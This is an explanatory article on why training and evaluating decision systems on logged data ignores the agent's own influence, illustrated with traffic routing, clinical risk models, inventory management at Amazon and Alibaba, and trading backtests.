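# How training on logged data hides an agent's own influence until deployment

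## What does a log leave out, and how does training turn that into an assumption?

Training on logged data means building a decision-making system from a record of the past. A hospital has files on the patients it treated, a broker has years of prices and orders, and a news site has a log of which headline it showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked. An engineer can use such a record to train a new system, or to estimate how well it would have done, before using it on real patients, markets or readers. The method is popular because live trials are slow and costly, and in medicine they can be unethical. But the record cannot react to the new system's actions as the live world can. For example, the prices in a file stay the same whatever a new trading program does. An agent (here, any system that chooses actions) therefore learns from data that its actions cannot change, although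 they will affect the world once it is deployed.

A *log* is a record of situations, actions and outcomes collected before the new agent existed. The *logging policy* is the rule, person or system that chose the actions in it. The *target policy* is the new policy that the engineer wants to train on the log or evaluate from it, and evaluating it from the log is called *off-policy evaluation*. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the usual case at a content platform, where one recommendation system filled the home page for some past period and the firm wants to use the data from that period to find out whether a different system would do better. The simplest way to find out is *replay*, where the engineer runs the target policy on the logged inputs. Those inputs stay the same whatever the policy does.

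Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) formalized replay for Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. For each visit, their log recorded some facts about the user, the article displayed, and whether the user clicked. Their procedure checks which article the new policy would have picked for each row, keeps the row if that matches the logged article, and discards it otherwise. If the logging policy chose uniformly at random among K articles, about one row in K survives, and Li and colleagues proved that the surviving rows are a fair sample of what the new policy would have met. The proof also assumes that every row is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, so what the site displayed at 9:00 can't affect who visits at 9:05 or what mood they are in.

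A log leaves out two things. The first is the outcomes of actions that the logging policy did not take, such as whether a user would have clicked on an article that never appeared. The second is the *response*, meaning how the environment would have changed because of the new agent's actions. Statisticians have many methods for handling the missing outcomes. The missing response is easier to overlook because no row has an empty cell for it. Anyone who replays the log and believes the result is making the *no-influence assumption* that the inputs would have been the same under the target policy. In economists' terms, the assumption treats the inputs as *exogenous* (unaffected by the agent's actions) when they may be *endogenous* (affected by them).

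### Two roads and 1,500 cars

In an invented example, 1,500 cars drive from a suburb into town every morning on one of two roads. Road A takes 15 + n_A/100 minutes, where n_A is the number of cars on it, and Road B takes 20 + n_B/100 minutes. Everybody takes A out of habit, so the log records 30 minutes for A and 20 minutes for B every morning. The road authority supplies the figure for B, which is empty.

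A company trains a route app on this log. For each driver, the app picks the road with the shorter logged time, which is B, with a forecast saving of 10 minutes. When the app launches, all 1,500 drivers follow it, and B now takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. Each driver loses 5 minutes instead of gaining 10, while A is empty and would take 15 minutes. Sending 1,000 cars along A and 500 along B would have saved each driver 5 minutes, because both roads would then take 25.

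Real traffic has the same structure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crowd leaving a concert. A navigation system names the fastest route, many people take it, and it stops being the fastest. *Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (2024) treats this loop as a basic difficulty of traffic modelling, since drivers choose routes based on forecasts and their choices change the traffic being forecast. Google Research measured the influence of a big app by altering the routes that Google Maps preferred in ten large US cities, and found that redirecting even a small fraction of trips improved driving speeds.

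### Why more of the same data does not help

Could a cleverer learning algorithm have caught the mistake? From this log, no. Picture a second town whose roads never clog, so that A takes 30 minutes and B takes 20 at any load. The two towns compare like this:

| Cars on A / on B | Roads that clog | Roads that never clog |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 / 0 (every morning in the log) | A 30, B 20 | A 30, B 20 |
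| 1,000 / 500 | A 25, B 25 | A 30, B 20 |
| 0 / 1,500 (after the app) | A 15, B 35 | A 30, B 20 |

The log contains only the first row, which is identical in both towns. Training computes a policy from the log, so it produces the same policy for both. Sending everyone to B is right in the second town but adds 5 minutes to everyone's trip in the first. Logging ten thousand more mornings would only add copies of the same row. A single morning with a different split of cars would distinguish the towns, as would knowledge from outside the log. Most readers find the app's error silly because they already know that roads clog. Far fewer people know how much a given order moves a given share price, or how a month of a certain kind of video changes a viewer's taste.

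Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved a general version of this argument. In their set-up, a person has features X, a system computes a score from X, and the eventual outcome Y depends on both. The running example is a lender whose score sets the interest rate, which in turn changes the chance of default. The lender wants to know what Y would be if someone set the score by hand. But if the old score was a fixed function of X, each X appears in the log with only one score. An explanation that ignores the score and attributes the outcome entirely to X then fits the log equally well. The effect of the score is therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. In causal inference this problem is called lack of overlap, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare it to fitting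 a regression to two perfectly correlated variables.

They also calculated how much error a model adds by ignoring the score. Suppose the outcome Y is some function of X plus α times the score, so that α measures how strongly the system influences what it predicts. A model that predicts Y from X alone is trained on data collected under the old score, then used after a new score replaces it. Under squared error, its added loss is α² times the average squared difference between the old and new scores. The added loss is zero if the system has no influence or if the new system acts just as the old one did. There would be no point in building a new system that met the second condition, and the route app is about as far from meeting it as possible because it reverses every driver's choice.

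The impossibility result has exceptions. If the old scores were partly random, the problem disappears for any score that had a chance of occurring. Assumptions about the form of the effect can also remove it. If the effects of features and score add up, and the score jumps at a threshold, then comparing people just above and just below the threshold shows what the jump did. But these exceptions depend on how the log was collected or on assumptions about the world, and more data can't substitute for either. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that the conclusions grow more brittle the further the new model departs from the old. In their experiments on partly simulated census data, giving the learner the old score as an extra input worsened its performance under a new model when none of the exceptions applied.

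### Three neighbouring faults

Overfitting also produces good results on logged data and bad results live, but it is a different problem. An overfitted model has learned accidents of a small sample. More data of the same kind fixes this, and a held-out test, on rows the engineer kept back from training, reveals it. The route app would get a perfect score on any held-out test, because A took 30 minutes and B took 20 on the held-out mornings too. The test rows come from the same record as the training rows, and the times in that record don't react to what the app does.

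Look-ahead bias occurs when a trading rule, tested on past prices, buys in the morning based on news that came out in the afternoon. Correct timestamps remove this error, but the rule is still tested on prices that its own orders never affected.

Data can also drift for reasons other than the agent's behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. They contrast this with a crash-prediction system that trains on summer data and then meets snow, which would have fallen anyway. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake, however, changes the collision record on which its successor will train. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, make the same distinction in a hospital, where an ageing population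 shifts the data whether or not the hospital uses a model, but a readmission forecast that triggers preventive care shifts them because the hospital uses it. If the change would have happened with the agent switched off, fresher data is a sensible remedy. If the agent causes the change, fresher data from the old policy contains no more of it than stale data does. In a live system both kinds of shift usually occur together, and an engineer cannot tell from falling performance alone which one is responsible.

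### The missing term

Write θ for the parameters of a model, z for one data point, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on that point, a number that is large when the model does badly. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from the distribution D. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes Risk(θ, D) smallest, with D fixed at the distribution behind the log. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that this standard formulation presupposes a data-generating process that no model can affect. Their field, *performative prediction*, studies models whose deployment changes the data they are judged on, and it replaces D with a function. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the distribution that arises once the model with parameters θ is in use. The loss that the deployed model incurs is then

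Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Now θ occurs twice. Training varies the first θ and holds the second fixed at the value set by the logging policy. The code averages the loss over the rows of a file, and changing θ changes the loss on each row but not the rows themselves. The omission in the log thus becomes the learner's assumption that the agent has no influence, even though no programmer wrote that assumption into the code.

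If φ stands for the logging policy, the deployed loss splits by simple arithmetic into

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner associate the first part with *learning*, which means doing well under present conditions, and the bracket with *steering*, which means shifting the data to a different distribution. For the route app, the first part is 20 minutes and the bracket adds 15, for a total of 35, but replay measures only the 20.

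Most models train by gradient descent, which takes many small steps in whatever direction lowers the loss. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient of the deployed loss into two terms. The first is the usual gradient of the loss with the distribution held fixed. The second comes from the effect of θ on the distribution, and for data with density p(z; θ) it is the average of ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ log p(z; θ). A learner on a fixed log cannot compute this second term, because the log contains data from only one setting of the distribution.

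The road example shows what the term does. Let q be the share of drivers whom the app sends to B. With the logged travel times, the average trip takes 30 − 10q minutes, so training raises q until it reaches 1. On the real roads, A takes 30 − 15q minutes and B takes 20 + 15q, so the average trip takes 30 − 25q + 30q². This average is lowest at q = 5/12, or 625 cars, where it is 24.8 minutes. With more than 1,250 cars on B, the average trip takes longer than it did before the app. The slope of the real average, −25 + 60q, is the sum of −10 + 30q, the effect of drivers changing roads while travel times stay fixed, and −15 + 30q, the effect of the travel times changing.

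At q = 0, the log correctly gives the first part of the slope, −10, but lacks the other −15, so replay understates the app's benefit. The first driver to leave A saves about 10 minutes and, by reducing traffic there, saves the remaining 1,499 drivers a total of about 15 minutes. At q = 1, the true slope is +35, a strong signal to reduce q, but the log still gives −10. The direction of the error depends on the response and can flip as the agent's reach grows, so the no-influence assumption isn't always optimistic, though people often describe it that way.

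Pricing is a starker case. In an example from Hamaguchi and colleagues, a seller sets a profit margin to maximize profit, which is margin times sales. If past sales figures stay fixed, a higher margin always gives more profit, so training would raise it without limit. In a real shop, sales would fall as the margin rose, but only the missing term accounts for that fall. Retraining on new sales figures after each price change does not by itself restore the term. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) finds that such methods generally settle on a worse solution than the best available one.

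### Whose influence is already in the log

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows the same omission as a graph, drawn for engineers who test computer networks by playing back recorded traffic. The graph has four nodes: hidden conditions, the agent's action, the recorded input, and the outcome. Arrows run from the hidden conditions to the input, and from both the input and the action to the outcome. In many real systems another arrow runs from the action to the input, and playback deletes it. Alomar and colleagues call this deletion the "exogenous trace" assumption.

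Alomar and colleagues studied this problem in video streaming. A video player picks a picture quality for each short chunk of film, and engineers commonly test a new player by replaying the download speeds that an old one recorded. But those speeds depend on the quality the old player chose. A connection takes time to reach the available capacity, so a player that requests small files may record a lower speed than the line could have supported. The data covered more than 230,000 viewing sessions on Puffer, an experimental service that assigns its algorithms to users at random. Because of the random assignment, the lines were alike on average for every algorithm, but the recorded speeds differed. When the researchers replayed one algorithm's recordings to predict how much video another would keep in its buffer, the prediction resembled the first algorithm's buffer more than the second's. A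 neural network that learned the buffer's behaviour from the data did no better.

The log includes the logging policy's influence, recorded in the same columns and units as everything else, and a learner trained on it models that influence as a fixed property of the environment.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but a simpler method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often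 than other patients. A model that learned from the logged survival that asthmatics were low-risk would have recommended sending them home, and following that recommendation would have removed the care that kept their death rate low.

The two-towns argument applies here almost unchanged. If a table of features and deaths has no column for treatment, it can look the same whether asthma protects against pneumonia or intensive care protects asthmatics. Better statistics do not remove the pattern. Caruana and colleagues found it again with a newer method in data on 14,199 patients. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) report that in a 1989 database, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death from pneumonia, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds, whichever type of model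 they used.

The neural networks were never used to treat patients, so the harm is a prediction, though a very credible one. The researchers judged them too risky, chiefly because nobody could inspect them for other rules of the same kind, and used logistic regression instead. The error came from an assumption about the data rather than a subtlety the machine missed. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) notes that the original researchers had data on survival under usual inpatient care but wanted to know about survival at home, and said openly that they were assuming the two to be similar for low-risk patients. For asthmatics they were not. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) warns more generally that a patient may look low-risk precisely because current care is adequate, so a low score does not justify reducing that care.

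### Four reaches of influence

"The agent influences its environment" covers several different things, and a method that handles one may be useless for the next. The ad system of a search engine has all of them. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, worked on the one behind Microsoft's Bing, where statistical models score the candidate ads and the scores help decide which ads appear. Influence can reach:

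1. The immediate outcome. The choice of ads affects whether this user clicks and what the advertiser pays.
2. Later states of the same user or episode. Too many irrelevant ads can train a user to ignore them, or to search somewhere else next week.
3. Other people or agents. Advertisers watch what their money brings in and adjust their bids, which changes the auction for everybody.
4. The next training set. The system collects clicks only on ads that it displayed, and those clicks train its successor.

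Off-policy evaluation works best for immediate outcomes. Douglas and colleagues use a set-up close to a contextual bandit, in which the agent encounters a situation, acts and receives a reward, and nothing carries over to the next round. They explicitly assume that the reward in a given situation depends only on the action in that situation. They find this assumption reasonable for a home page with a single slot, but doubtful for feeds with many slots or for social platforms. The assumption is still used. *Beyond IPS* (2026), on the evaluation of advertising systems, lists among its limitations a replay assumption and the assumption that the reward from showing an ad does not depend on which policy showed it.

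Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of actions, lets later states depend on earlier actions, so its equations can represent an agent's influence on the same user over time. But a log still contains only the sequences that the logging policy produced.

In the road example, a lone driver who follows the app does save 10 minutes, so a test on one car would have confirmed the forecast. The forecast fails only because 1,499 other drivers follow the app too. In other cases, a single decision can have several effects at once. When a bank charges a risky applicant a higher rate, that rate makes default more likely. If the bank rejects the applicant, its next dataset has no repayment record for that person, which Fybish and Susnjak count as a separate feedback loop.

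Influence on later behaviour is also hard to notice because it is slow. A search engine serves thousands of pages a second, and each page slightly affects the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers. According to Bottou and colleagues, these effects take a few weeks to become measurable. To make statistical analysis possible, they treat each page as a separate trial whose outcome does not affect the others. They call this the isolation assumption, after the isolated systems of thermodynamics. They then use the log to estimate how a new model would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". That question is well defined and the log often contains enough data to answer it, but no deployment will test the answer, because users and advertisers will react. They consider the assumption true only up to a point. They say anyone who relies on it should track other measures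 alongside revenue, such as human ratings of ad relevance and estimates of what advertisers gain, because a system can easily raise revenue for a while at the expense of users and advertisers.

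## When is it safe to assume that the agent has no influence?

Some agents barely affect the data that engineers replay to them. A cloud company, for example, chooses which physical server will run each virtual machine that a customer rents. A poor choice wastes space and may leave no room for a large request later, but the company can calculate these effects because they fall on its own servers. The choice hardly changes what customers will request tomorrow. Similarly, a trader who places small orders in a busy market has little effect on the market data.

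Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, give a formal definition of such problems. An *exogenous decision process* splits the situation into an exogenous part, ξ, which develops in the same way whatever the agent does, and an endogenous part, x, which depends on the agent's past actions. For the cloud company, ξ is the stream of requests and x is the free space on each server. At step t the agent picks an action a_t, the next input ξ_t arrives, and two known functions give the new state and the reward:

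x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, ξ_t)  and  reward_t = r(x_t, a_t, ξ_t).

The engineer knows everything except the distribution of ξ.

Neither of the two gaps in an ordinary log matters here. The functions f and r give the outcome of any action, whether or not it was tried. The only response to the agent's actions is the change in x, which f includes. An engineer can therefore replay the logged ξ, run any policy on it, and recompute the rest.

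The same recipe would have worked for the route app if the company had known the congestion formulas. The 1,500 morning departures were exogenous, so the company could have replayed those and used the formulas to recalculate the travel times from the number of cars on each road. Instead, it replayed the recorded travel times. Knowing f and r matters as much as the independence of ξ. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner in an exogenous decision process never needs to experiment, because every logged run of ξ is informative about every policy. It also proves that if f or r is unknown, then for any learner that never experiments, there is some problem on which its losses, compared with the best policy, grow in proportion to time.

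### Three weeks in a shop

Deciding how much stock to order is the best-developed application. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues built such a system at Amazon, described in *Deep Inventory Management* (2022). They treat demand, selling price, purchase cost and the supplier's delivery time as exogenous. They argue that price matching ties the selling price to what competitors charge, though it might look like the retailer's own choice. The endogenous part is the stock, which follows from simple bookkeeping. This week's stock is last week's leftover plus arriving orders, sales are the smaller of demand and stock, and unmet demand is lost.

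Suppose a shop starts with empty shelves, buys units for $6 each and sells them for $10. Its orders arrive immediately. The old policy ordered 100 units every week, and the owner wants to know how ordering 70 would have done.

| Week | Demand (replayed) | Old policy: stock / sold / left | New policy: stock / sold / left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 / 60 / 40 | 70 / 60 / 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 140 / 90 / 50 | 80 / 80 / 0 |
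| 3 | 50 | 150 / 50 / 100 | 70 / 50 / 20 |

The demand column comes straight from the log, and the owner recomputes the rest. Copying the logged sales would have been a mistake, since the log has 90 sales in week 2 and the new policy has only 80 units on the shelf. Over three weeks the old policy earns $2,000 and spends $1,800, for a profit of $200. The new one loses ten sales but earns $1,900 on purchases of $1,260, for a profit of $640. (This counts leftover stock as worthless. If leftovers were worth more than $5.50 each, the old policy would win.)

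### One log, any policy

The same calculation works for orders other than 70. The owner could use the same three demand figures to test an order of 71, or a neural network that picks a different order each week. The replay for news articles wasted far more data because it could use only matching rows. If a shop chose between two order sizes at random each week, a given 26-week plan would match the log about once in 67 million tries. When the equations are known, the shop can calculate the plan's result without finding a match.

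Learning then reduces to ordinary supervised learning, in which the same test examples can score any model because the model's answers don't alter them. Each product's history is one example, and the policy's profit on that history is the score. Madeka and colleagues proved a bound on the error. Suppose there are N independent products, T weeks and M candidate policies, and that the weekly reward lies between R_min and R_max. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average profit in replay differs from the true expected profit, for all M policies at once, by at most

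T (R_max − R_min) √( ln(2M/δ) / 2N ).

For a single policy, this bound is about 0.5% of the widest possible range of profit, given 80,000 products (the number in the paper's data) and 95% confidence. For a million candidate policies, it only doubles, to about 1%. The range may be much wider than a typical profit, so the guarantee is looser than these percentages suggest. The bound also covers only sampling error. If orders affect demand, adding products doesn't reduce the resulting error.

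Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, gives a more general condition for valid replay. Rege asks how the final model of a learner that updates as data arrive would differ if one observation had counted for less. An analyst can keep all later data as logged, which is replay, or let the altered learner collect new data from that point. The two methods agree on average if, from that observation on, the distribution of the next data point given the history doesn't depend on the learner's state. Changing the learner then changes what it learns from the data but not which data arrive. For the shop, the condition is that next week's demand has the same distribution under any ordering policy.

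When the condition fails, replay omits a correction term. The term behaves like a covariance between how much the altered learner shifts the probability of each possible future and how good the final result is in that future. It is zero if the probabilities don't shift or if every future gives an equally good result. So an agent can influence its data harmlessly if the influence doesn't affect the score. Rege also proved that, for a learner choosing repeatedly between two options, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate if the learner keeps trying both. With large updates, replay can get the sign of the effect wrong.

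Sinclair and colleagues also use the exogenous structure to speed up training. In their example, a sailor must pick a route before knowing the wind. An east wind (probability 0.49) makes route 1 take 100 minutes and route 2 take 1 minute, while a west wind makes them take 50 and 51 minutes. (The time units are added here.) Route 2 is much better on average, at 26.5 minutes against 74.5. An ordinary reinforcement learner would have to sail both routes many times to learn this, because the wind makes the results noisy. But once the sailor knows the day's wind, they can work out how long both routes would have taken, so each trip compares the two routes directly.

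*Hindsight learning* extends this to long sequences. A planner uses the whole logged ξ to compute the best decisions after the fact, and the policy trains on the resulting values. With access to the future, the planner would pick route 1 on a west-wind day, which is a poor guide for choosing a route when the wind is unknown. The method therefore averages over many possible futures before it scores the present action, and lets the planner use foresight only for later decisions. This still makes the later decisions look too good, but Sinclair and colleagues find the resulting bias small in many resource problems. On real request histories from a large cloud provider, hindsight learning was the only method that consistently beat the rules in current use, by 0.1% to 5%. That test was itself a replay, so it measures how well the method learns when requests are exogenous but can't show whether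 they are.

### Trials at Amazon and Alibaba

In replay, Madeka and colleagues' policy earned 79% of what a planner with perfect foresight would earn, compared with 65% for a standard ordering rule. They then tested it in the real world by randomly assigning 10,000 products to either the new policy or Amazon's existing system for 26 weeks. Stock was about 12% lower under the new policy (plus or minus 6 points), with no statistically significant difference in revenue.

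Random assignment makes this the cleanest of the published comparisons. The revenue difference was not significant, but without a confidence interval a reader can't tell how large a loss the trial could have missed. The trial also measured stock and revenue rather than the profit score from the replay, so it doesn't check the replay's forecast. A policy trained on a somewhat wrong simulation can still beat an older system. The trial covered 10,000 products, which is few for a company of Amazon's size, so it could easily have missed an influence that appears only when the whole catalogue changes policy.

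Alibaba has the opposite problem. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2025 Alibaba's system managed restocking for everything the company itself sells on its Tmall site, over a million combinations of product and warehouse. No such products were left outside the system for comparison. The paper offers three earlier comparisons, each with a different weakness.

In July 2024 the company piloted the policy on 10% of its imported products and compared how they changed over time with how the other 90% did. Stockouts fell by 0.83% and the average time a unit spent in storage fell by 9.53 days. But the company had picked products with serious inventory problems, and products chosen at their worst tend to improve anyway. In April 2025, after a rollout to all imported and 87% of domestic products, the team simulated what the old system would have done that month. Compared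 with the simulation, the new policy cut storage time by one day for imported goods and two for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. The simulation relies on the no-influence assumption, so this comparison can't be evidence for it. Storage time for imported goods in July and August 2025 was 20% lower than in the same months of 2024, but that comparison doesn't control for anything else that had changed.

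Taken together, these results make it quite believable that replay-trained ordering works. They are much weaker evidence that demand ignores the orders.

### Where the split leaks

The three-week example assumed that the log recorded demand, but real logs record sales. If the shop had been ordering 70 all along, its log would show 80 sales in week 2 and no trace of the ten customers who left empty-handed. Replaying 80 as if it were demand would make any policy that stocks more look worse than it is. Statisticians call such data *censored*. The old policy influenced the supposedly exogenous sales column, much as it influenced the recorded download speeds in video streaming.

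Madeka and colleagues repair the column with page views, which an online shop can count even when an item is sold out. They estimate the rate at which views of an available item turn into purchases, and apply that rate to the views that came while it was unavailable:

corrected demand = sales + (conversion rate × views while out of stock).

If 800 people viewed the item while it was in stock and 80 bought it, the conversion rate is 10%. Another 100 views after it sold out add 10 units, which restores the true demand of 90. The correction assumes that late visitors would have bought at the same rate as early ones. It also takes the page views as given, though they could depend on stock if, say, the site's search results rank sold-out items lower. Madeka and colleagues proved that an imperfect correction adds error to the replay's estimate in proportion to the average error in reconstructing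 the missing data. Alibaba's published account gives no such formula, and Alibaba extrapolates from the time of day the item ran out.

An agent's orders can also affect deliveries, since a supplier may take longer over a large order or send only part of it. The log has no delivery time for a week without an order, so Madeka and colleagues had to draw delivery times from a forecasting model. Their simulation assumed that suppliers always deliver in full, and they warn that this could reverse the ranking of policies. A policy that habitually over-orders looks wasteful in such a simulation but may do better in reality, because the extra stock is a buffer when suppliers fall short.

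Where the agent puts its stock affects demand, which the basic model treats as exogenous. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) describes a retailer with ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles. Four orders from Los Angeles have to ship across the country, leaving six units in New York. With five units in each city, the same orders would ship locally and cheaply, but the log contains only the first arrangement. Demand would change too, because a customer who sees a faster delivery promise is more likely to buy.

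To solve this, they propose replaying visits to product pages, which come earlier than purchases. For each visit, they would look up the delivery promise that the visitor would have seen under the new stock arrangement, then work out whether the visitor would have bought. They keep each visitor's logged decision as far as possible. For example, if a faster promise raises the purchase rate from 10% to 12%, everyone who bought still buys, and each person who didn't buy now does so with probability 0.02/0.90, or about 2%. The visits still have to be exogenous, but that is a weaker assumption than exogenous purchases.

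Products also compete for space. In the basic model each product has its own history, so 80,000 products count as 80,000 examples. A warehouse limit links them, because ordering more of one item leaves less room for the others. In *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024) point out that Amazon's capacity has only one historical record, regardless of the number of products, so they test policies on many randomly generated capacity histories. In one set of tests, an ordering policy that ignored the limits exceeded them by 31% on average, and adding a system that charges products for warehouse space cut this to 2.4%. Many of the generated limits were tighter than real ones, but a plan that looks profitable for each product separately may still need more space than the warehouse has. Eisenach and colleagues still prove a guarantee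 for replay, on the condition that changing one product's history changes total orders by no more than a fixed amount. The guarantee no longer applies if the effects of such a change can spread through the whole catalogue.

### Simulated orders against real ones

In October 2026, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon published a more direct check in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*. They compared simulated with realized outcomes in two past deployments. The first was randomized and covered about 20,000 products for a year, and the later one covered about 100,000 for three months. For the first, they fitted a line through the origin to predict each real weekly figure from its simulated counterpart. A slope of 1 means the simulation gets the scale right.

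The slope was 0.99 to 1.00 for sales but only 0.70 to 0.71 for orders, so real orders were roughly 30% smaller than simulated ones. The sales result is weaker evidence than it looks because the simulation received the real demand and restarted from the real stock every week, and sales equal demand whenever stock is ample. Orders are a harder test because the policy itself produces them. Wang and colleagues suggest that practical constraints in Amazon's systems alter orders after the policy issues them, though they can't confirm the cause from their data. If they are right, the error comes from the supposedly known equations rather than from any reaction by customers.

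They also tested exogeneity. Since the first deployment was randomized, demand, price, cost and delivery time should have been the same on average for products under the new and old policies if orders didn't affect them. Price and cost showed no clear difference, but demand and delivery time differed by small, statistically significant amounts. The orders may have affected them, or the two policies may have left different gaps in the data for the corrections to fill. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the split is an approximation.

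An approximate simulation of a new policy can be much better training data than an accurate record of the old one. Wang and colleagues trained one forecasting model on simulated runs of the new policy, and the same kind of model on real data from before its deployment. Both predicted the total volume of goods arriving at the warehouses. The simulation-trained model's average percentage error was 1.2 to 3.1 points lower in the first deployment, where the uncertainty intervals overlap, and 12.5 to 18.7 points lower in the second. For forecasts three weeks ahead in the second deployment, its error was 9.4%, compared with 28.1% for the model trained on real data. Arriving goods are endogenous, so the real data reflected the old policy's decisions.

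### Checking a replay column by column

An engineer can apply the same reasoning to any planned replay by checking whether the agent's actions could affect each column that will stay fixed. Orders affect sales through the stock on the shelf, so the engineer should recompute sales. Orders might also affect demand through delivery promises, in which case it is safer to replay page visits. They probably don't affect the weather. Whether an effect exists depends on the scale at which the agent acts, and as with the route app, the engineer should consider the scale of the full deployment.

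The engineer can then work out how much the column would have to change to alter the decision. In the three-week example, the new policy leads by $440, so at $10 a unit it would have to lose another 44 sales, or 23% of its total, before the old policy did as well. If emptier shelves put off 2% of customers, the owner should still order 70. The route app had far less room for error. Its predicted saving of 10 minutes disappears once 1,000 cars use Road B, and the app sent 1,500 there.

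## What does a trading backtest miss when the agent's orders move the price?

In trading, replay is called a *backtest*. The no-influence assumption is that the strategy's orders would have had little or no effect on the historical prices. Ponomareva and Calinescu accept backtests on that condition in *Revisiting Agent-Based Models of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*. Common commercial tools make the same assumption. Byrd (2025) writes in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* that MetaTrader, OneTick and QuantConnect all test a single strategy against data that does not adapt to it.

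*Market impact* is the price change that a trader's own orders cause. For a large fund, its cost can exceed the strategy's expected profit.

### Four ways to fill an order

For each share, most exchanges keep a *limit order book*, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A *limit order* sets the worst price a trader will take, and waits in the book if no one will trade at that price. A *market order* trades immediately at the best prices available.

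Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, print an example of a book. The best buyer offers $585.33. Sellers want $585.94 for the first 200 shares, $585.98 for the next 200, $586.10 for another 200, $586.89 for 300 more and $586.95 for the last 50. Suppose a strategy sends a market order to buy 900 shares. Different backtests would charge it different prices:

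| How the backtest fills the order | Average price paid | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| At the last traded price or the midpoint between buyers and sellers | $585.64 (midpoint) | The gap between buyers and sellers, the order's size, all reactions |
| At the best quoted price | $585.94 | The order's size, all reactions |
| By using up the offers in the book | $586.30 | Other traders' reactions |
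| At a recorded price plus a charge from an impact formula | Depends on the formula | Whatever the formula does not cover |

The midpoint and the price the order gets by consuming the book differ by 67 cents a share, or about 11 basis points (hundredths of a percent), which is at least as much as many trading signals are worth.

An impact formula can include the average effect of other traders' reactions, and some backtests also use such a formula to shift later prices. The rest of the record, including volumes and other traders' orders, usually stays the same.

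### What other traders do next

*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) distinguishes direct impact, which comes from using up offers in the book, from indirect impact, which comes from other traders adjusting their behaviour. An engineer can work out the direct part from recorded book data, but not the indirect part. After the 900-share purchase, only 50 shares remain on sale, at $586.95. Sellers might quickly post new offers near the old price, or they might suspect that the buyer knows something they don't and ask for more.

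Even the direct part is less reliable than it looks. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) calculated what orders of various sizes would have cost against the recorded book, and found that the book's depth can't explain how real impact varies with order size. Traders look at the book before they order, and in AstraZeneca shares, about 87% of the market orders that immediately moved the price exactly matched the volume available at the best price on the other side. So the log mostly shows what happens when people size their orders to fit the book, which a new agent may not do.

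Reactions also depend on what other traders know. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, studied Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange with a built-in program that splits a large order into regular slices. Anyone can see the order's size and direction from the start. They compared 465,000 of these visible orders with 4.3 million that traders had split up privately. The visible orders moved the price about 9 basis points less than comparable hidden ones, and while they ran, other traders posted more offers on the side the program needed. Traders who choose to trade in public may have less private information, so visibility may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a book-consuming replay would fill both kinds of order the same way.

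Balch and colleagues compared replay with a market that reacts. For the replay, they inserted one market order, twice the size of the best offer, into an hour of recorded orders. They ran this 100 times with a buy order and 100 times with a sell order. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. After the sales it returned to that path and stayed there, but after the purchases it moved closer without settling.

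The reacting market was a simulated exchange with 100 simple traders, who decide at random whether to buy or sell and set their prices using noisy estimates of the share's value. Each simulation ran twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order that took every offer within 1% of the best price and once without it. This time, the price settled at a new level after the order.

The two tests used large orders of different sizes, so the distances the price moved aren't comparable, but the reasons for the different endings are clearer. In the replay, the recorded orders keep arriving at prices that made sense on the original path, which pulls the price back. In the simulation, traders who sold to the large buyer hold fewer shares afterwards and value the next share differently, and some accept the new quotes to trade quickly.

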